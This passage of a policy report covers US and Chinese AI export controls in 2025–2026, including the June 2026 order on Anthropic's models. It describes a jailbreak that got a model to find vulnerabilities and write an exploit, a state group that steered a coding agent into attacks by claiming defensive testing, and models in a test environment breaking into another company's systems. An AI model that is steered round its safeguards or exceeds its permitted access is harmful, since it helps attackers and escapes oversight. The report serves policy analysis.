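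The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments of the same chips to China directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first to qualify. On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for most chips that stay in the country. The government could then collect its share as a tax on imports, which is easier to defend in court than a tax on exports.

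The limit on sales to China is generous, at half of a product's American shipments. For every million H200s sold to Americans, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, about three times Huawei's maximum output for 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. But the limit does discourage Nvidia from designing another chip only for China, because a chip without American sales would have no allowance.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which would help it build better frontier models. That seems right about supply, although how many chips China receives also depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many imports Beijing permits.

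The January rule also treated Chinese companies differently at home and abroad. A company in Shanghai could receive case-by-case review of an H200 order, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

### American systems for export, and terms for the UAE

The administration wanted to sell as much as possible to friendly countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies would propose packages that combined chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government would support the packages it chose with diplomacy and finance. The order's stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Under the programme, a large cluster of American chips in the Gulf counted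 as a success, whereas the Diffusion Rule had treated it mainly as a risk. Exporters still had to follow the export controls.

The UAE benefited most from this change. BIS had required licences to export chips there since 2023, partly because of concern about Emirati companies' links to China. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the National Law Review's estimate of about 54,000 TPP per chip, that comes to 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year limit for the whole country.

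BIS made the favourable treatment general in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence, but officials review applications under a presumption of approval. An exporter needs no licence if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of pre-approved organisations. Controls based on how a buyer uses the chips still apply, so an Emirati data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies faces the same restrictions as one in Malaysia.

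### Renting what one cannot buy

While the US government bargained over the H20 and the H200, Chinese companies were renting access to better chips in other companies' data centres. BIS had advised for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But the rule did not specify whether chips bought by a data centre in Malaysia, for example, counted as being "for" its Chinese tenants, and many companies assumed that they did not.

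The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026. If so, Chinese companies would need a third more computing power at home to replace all of it. The estimate is rough because customs records do not cover rented computing.

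Renting chips has one advantage for the United States over selling them. Rented chips stay in a third country, where the operator can cut off a customer if Washington demands it, whereas nobody can cut off access to an H200 in Shanghai. But a company that has trained a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep the model even if it is cut off later.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, provided Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Many lawyers thought such rentals were legal. But US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves to China.

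The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Commerce agents carried out on-site checks with Singaporean law enforcement, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia have said they are investigating whether chips or servers that passed through Malaysia went on to destinations other than those the shippers had declared.

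In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* cites a New York Times report that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited a businesswoman close to Huang. China rejects that report. These accounts do not show that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

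The affair also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that the decision was Commerce's. Trump told reporters that there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and said both were acceptable.

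Days after Huang's resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on rented computing. Its unusual announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy around Huang had driven the rule. The timing fits his view, but Congress and BIS had worried about rented computing for years.

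### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", the government's official term since September.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

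The limit equals about 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five Nvidia racks of 72 B200s each. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer in the middle group buy each year without a licence. 758 H100s could still complete the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, but it would take about five months instead of two.

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which are separate sites networked to share work as a single system, even if the link is purely digital. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between linked sites. This closes the most obvious way round the limit for a company that wants to train one large model, because its chips need to work together. The rule is less effective against a company that only wants to run a finished model for its customers, because copies of the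 model can run independently in unconnected data centres. Each data centre could stay below 12 million TPP while the company's total grew.

#### Checking the customer's customers

The rule depends on what a supplier knows, which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier must therefore find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

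The checks also have to cover intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier may need a licence if the data centre rents to, for example, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. This makes it harder to evade the controls through an intermediary, but a supplier in California can probably learn little about what the data centre's customers do for their own clients.

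Obligations continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents Chinese customers more computing power than permitted, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the supplier must warn the recipient of this rule when the original shipment needs no licence. American cloud companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad.

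Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing access to future exports. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no decision by the deadline.

#### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese shopping and social media companies also use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show people. The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for such "commercial recommender systems", if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

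The exemption spares some ordinary business, but it will be hard to enforce. Chips that rank videos during the day can train a language model at night, and BIS cannot tell which they are doing from the number of chips or the customer's name. The rule relies mainly on the exporter to report what the chips are computing.

#### Five more countries, and foreign factories

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. When it reviews applications, it looks at how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to the National Law Review. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files the monthly reports. Microsoft, for example, could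 equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. The Diffusion Rule had set limits in advance for most of the world. Under the new rule, BIS singles out five countries and warns the others.

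A third set of changes covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Factories now have fewer ways to show that such a chip is too weak to need a licence. BIS wants to prevent cases like the TSMC dies that ended up with Huawei. The change also hurts some US partners. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, because Israel is not among the countries whose designers can qualify more easily.

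### Legal doubts and remaining gaps

The law firms mainly question whether BIS has the power to do all this. The 2018 act lets it control goods, software and technology, and for years BIS said that renting out computing power was none of these. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the bill. BIS answers that it is regulating the chips and how their owners use them. That argument is probably strongest for new shipments, because BIS has long set conditions on how exported goods are used. It looks weaker for a Malaysian operator that bought its chips legally two years ago and has only taken on a new customer. The question may not reach a court soon, because the act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions.

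In its explanation of the rule, BIS also now says that its October 2023 controls already required a licence where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that went ahead without a licence "should submit" a voluntary disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice now has to choose between reporting itself for something it believed was legal and hoping that BIS does not pursue the matter.

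The largest gap is inside the United States, because the rule covers only exports and transfers abroad. According to the National Law Review, a Chinese company could still rent thousands of H100s from an American data centre. American officials can at least inspect such a site and order it to stop. But the gap matters if the rule is meant to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models, because they can do so on rented chips in any country.

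Like the earlier chip controls, the rule imposes no safety requirements, so a developer from Britain or the UAE can rent any number of chips without testing its models.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and had not changed it by the start of December. In the week Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures.

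The November rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its control on model weights. As a result, BIS has no general licence requirement for exporting the weights of a leading American model, although it now limits how much computing power a Chinese company may rent in Malaysia.

### Chip bills in Congress

Many members of Congress think export controls should depend less on each president's bargaining, and members of both parties have sponsored bills to tighten them. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, has got furthest. It would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, which would settle most of the doubt about the agency's authority. It could also cover data centres in the United States. The House passed the bill on 12 January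 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq reports that the Senate version's sponsors and cosponsors include two Republicans and two Democrats, but the Senate has not passed it.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check their location, and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. This targets smuggling, which the November rule addresses only through licences and paperwork. It would not limit renting, since a chip in Malaysia can serve Chinese customers remotely without leaving its declared location.

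The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review, and possibly block, sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it already can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. If it had been law when Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, Congress could have voted on them before any chips shipped. Blocking a sale over a president's veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the bill would probably do more to make such deals public than to stop them.

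Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and would extend the American controls to those countries' companies if they refused. The bill might reduce the billions that Chinese firms still spend legally on foreign machines. It would also further strain an arrangement that has worked partly because the Dutch and Japanese governments could present the restrictions as their own decisions.

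The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. In January 2026, BIS adopted a milder version, requiring H200 exporters to certify that their sales to China would not delay American orders. Other chip bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

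## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and US voluntary testing

Until June 2026 the US government had used export controls on AI mainly to restrict chips and chipmaking machines. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later in return for safety commitments. This access rule changed how a developer guards its models, though only at one company and through private letters.

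### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

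Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

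The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required an individual licence for any foreign national's access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a report in News Times (2026) based on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

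Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that disabling the models for all customers was the only way to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They asked for answers by 26 June.

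On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic could supply it without a licence to organisations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

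Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

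### A licence requirement in a letter

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that certain exports need a licence even if no published rule requires one. It had used such a letter in April 2025 to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Competitors and customers may not know the terms unless the recipient or a journalist reveals them.

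Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

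Neither legal basis fit the order well. The House members noted that the act requires agencies to consult each other and give public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had done so. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including an engineer at a bank in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The department could answer that a Chinese agency might get access through a front company in a friendly country. BIS worries about chips passing through third countries for the same reason.

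The larger legal dispute is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a customer in Canada who sends it a question receives an answer but never the model. Under BIS's long-standing advice on remote computing, that was not an export. The June letter nevertheless treated such access as a "release" of controlled technology. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item.

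The government's position has some merit. If a model writes a working exploit for a user abroad, that user has received something useful for an attack, wherever the weights are stored. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have meant to control only such offensive output, not AI models in general. But the order didn't make that distinction, and it applied equally to a foreigner who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

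Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The withdrawal has made a court less likely to settle that question. BIS avoided the same problem in its November rule on rented computing by regulating the chips instead.

BIS had a more orderly option. Its control list has a temporary category for newly identified technologies, and Mayer Brown points out that BIS could publish a control there once it knew which technical features concerned it. Every developer could then see which features would make a model subject to the control.

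### The government's reasons

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited the risk of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the attackers got the model to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work by claiming it was defensive testing. The attacks succeeded in only a few cases. The group used a commercial product and stole no weights, so a control on weights would not have stopped them.

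It is less clear that the Amazon jailbreak added to this risk. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading an open-weight model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

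The government's better argument was that the bypass mattered more than the particular flaws, because if a simple request could get past the safeguards, a cleverer one might reach something worse. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it said that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that Amazon's bypass had reached only requests within that margin. Thousands of hours of testing before release, in which the US and British governments took part, had found no universal jailbreak. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to be withdrawn.

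Even if the government was right about the danger, restricting access by nationality was a poor remedy. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners, it could have complied by blocking them and leaving Fable 5 unrepaired for Americans, including criminals. The order forced a repair mainly because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign and had to fix the model to get any of them back. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

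### Officials choosing customers

OpenAI went through a milder version of this process, without an export order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It did so at the government's request and called the arrangement a short-term step. The request must have been hard to refuse two weeks after the shutdown of Anthropic's models.

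Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who objected to officials choosing a company's customers. Axios reported that OpenAI also called the government reviews unsustainable. A place on the list is worth money because a business with early access to a strong model can fix its software or build new products before its rivals. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change Anthropic's list at any time.

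The argument for a list is that when a model can find unknown flaws, power companies and hospitals that get it first can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had already taken a similar approach by giving Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The objection is therefore strongest against a list with no published criteria and no way to apply or appeal, and weaker against staged release in general.

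### What allies learned

Unlike chip controls, which usually distinguish between Britain and China, the June order treated them alike. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore it to partners abroad.

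Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that the country where a model is made can now revoke access to it. The June interruption showed that the risk of depending on American models was no longer just theoretical. They don't claim that it left allies defenceless, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, but they expect the exposure to grow as models improve. The practical harm in June was probably small, because the models had been on sale for three days and older ones remained available.

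Few allies can solve the problem by training their own frontier models. The cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, pooled regional capacity and the ability to run models on a country's own infrastructure. They also suggest keeping open-weight models in reserve, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ally that relies on them may face a different political risk.

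Competitors saw the order as an opportunity. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the order. Its developer, Z.ai, can't have built the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. The Japanese company Sakana is a clearer example, because it advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

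Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order shut American developers' own engineers out of their best models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That figure overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule exempts. Shutting out the rest would still be a serious problem for a company that needs its own staff to repair the model.

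### The executive order on voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump took a different approach in an executive order that asks developers to cooperate with government testing but doesn't require it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Nearly all its instructions are to federal agencies. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Within 60 days, agencies had to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it.

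The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help select those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The threshold for coverage concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

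The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. This limits agencies' powers under that section but not under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require Anthropic to obtain licences under the 2018 act without breaching the order. A developer that refuses a voluntary test now knows that the government can do this. Spencer Fane argues that letters imposing such requirements, backed by criminal penalties, make the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

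#### A framework without a published text

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August, and those present agreed to it. The government did not plan to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) pieces together the framework's contents from sources and other reports. It applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company limits its own employees' access.

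That last condition goes further than most testing proposals because it addresses the risk that a company will misuse or lose control of a model it has never released. But it applies only during the review, and a developer may already have used the model internally for months before then.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, even though safety testing before release matters more for them because nobody can recall them afterward. One practical reason is that Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models and are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But the framework also leaves out American open-weight developers, some of whom fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

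Critics with different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire, the former official who had defended the chip controls, said that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train for it, but that doesn't explain why the government had to withhold the definitions and procedures too.

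### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

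The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model itself;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
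- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. None of this is legally binding, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't name auditors or set technical standards for them. The four layers also don't require companies to publish an audit or hold back a model that fails one.

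As written, the accord covers more than the June executive order, which measures only cyber abilities and concentrates on the weeks before release. The accord also includes biological and chemical threats, applies during training and addresses models that act in ways their developers did not intend. It was a political change as well, since *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

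It is unclear how much the accord changes company behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, criticised the accord for letting companies "define what counts as safety", in comments to the BBC reported by MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but a company that sets a low standard can pass the audit with a dangerous model. The accord does say that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law over time.

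### No to global rules, and two views of Anthropic

The administration rejected international rules more firmly. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, its delegation promoted American technology as a way for allies to gain "AI sovereignty" and rejected global AI governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, a week before the accord, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed pre-emptive regulation. The June order weakened the sovereignty argument. Washington can cut off an American model that an ally's services are built on, even if the ally controls its own data and data centres.

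The government also treated Anthropic inconsistently. In a separate dispute, the company had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

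The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is hard to reconcile with the June order, which pressed Anthropic to control its models more tightly. The two positions concern different customers, and an army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might change its software in wartime. But a developer also needs that ability to repair a safeguard or stop a misbehaving model, as a safety rule would require.

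Commerce and the Pentagon also disagreed about whether to trust the company. In a 2 September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had done what the administration asked.

### What the order did for safety

The most concrete result was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If weaker models could do everything that Amazon got Fable 5 to do, the classifier improved safety only slightly.

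Anthropic's wider promises could matter more. It offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work with its testers, computing power for joint research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the government could now threaten to bring back the controls if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

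The same threat could be used for almost anything, because the commitments are vague and their full terms are not public. Spencer Fane notes that the final letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Rival developers can't tell from the letter how strong their own safeguards must be. Developers may also become more reluctant to share evidence of jailbreaks if a report about one model can lead to its removal from the market within hours.

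Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a standard that might prevent this. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's evidence is right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, and the government would have had little reason to act. That result would favor Anthropic, which helped draft the scale, and this is a reason for someone other than the developers to set the final version. But even an imperfect scale would have let both sides argue on 12 June about the jailbreak's severity as well as nationality.

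An incident in July exposed a different gap. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that rules on the terms of release do not address this kind of failure, which came from poor containment. Neither an export licence nor a review that began shortly before launch would have prevented the break-in, because it involved no foreign customer and happened during an internal test. The accord does address the problem by calling for controls during training, but it lets each company decide which controls are enough.

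Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. At the end of June it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Trahan argued that this oversight belongs in an agency where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus", as Nolan reported.

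## China's export controls, domestic AI rules and new international organisation

China relies on other countries for advanced chips but dominates the supply of several metals used to make them. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines. Beijing has controlled exports of these metals much as Washington has controlled exports of chips, and has begun to do the same with its AI models. China also has binding rules for AI services at home, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation for AI.

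### Gallium, germanium, antimony and rare earths

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since August 2023. It extended its controls on graphite later that year and added antimony in 2024.

On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on memory and chipmaking machines, the ministry issued an order restricting exports specifically to the United States. Guangxi News' *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints the order. Its first clause bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, the ministry would in principle refuse to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and would check buyers of graphite more strictly. A company in a third country that passed Chinese material on to an American company would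 also break Chinese law.

The ministry cited national security and China's international non-proliferation duties. Most observers saw the order as retaliation for the American chip rules, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures.

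### How the October 2025 rules worked

On 9 October 2025 the ministry claimed authority over trade between other countries. MOFCOM's *公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping listed rare-earth goods from one foreign country to another, if the goods came from China or were made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology. It also covered certain foreign-made goods if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese magnet worth $100 would need a Chinese licence to go to Germany if it contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with controlled American content is 25%.

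The ministry planned to refuse military users, companies on its control lists, and any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this "50% rule" mirrors a recent American one. Officials would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips of 256 layers or more, and research on AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found these terms almost identical to those in BIS's controls on China.

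According to UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026), a companion rule barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth mines and magnet factories without permission. BIS had similarly restricted Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories since 2022.

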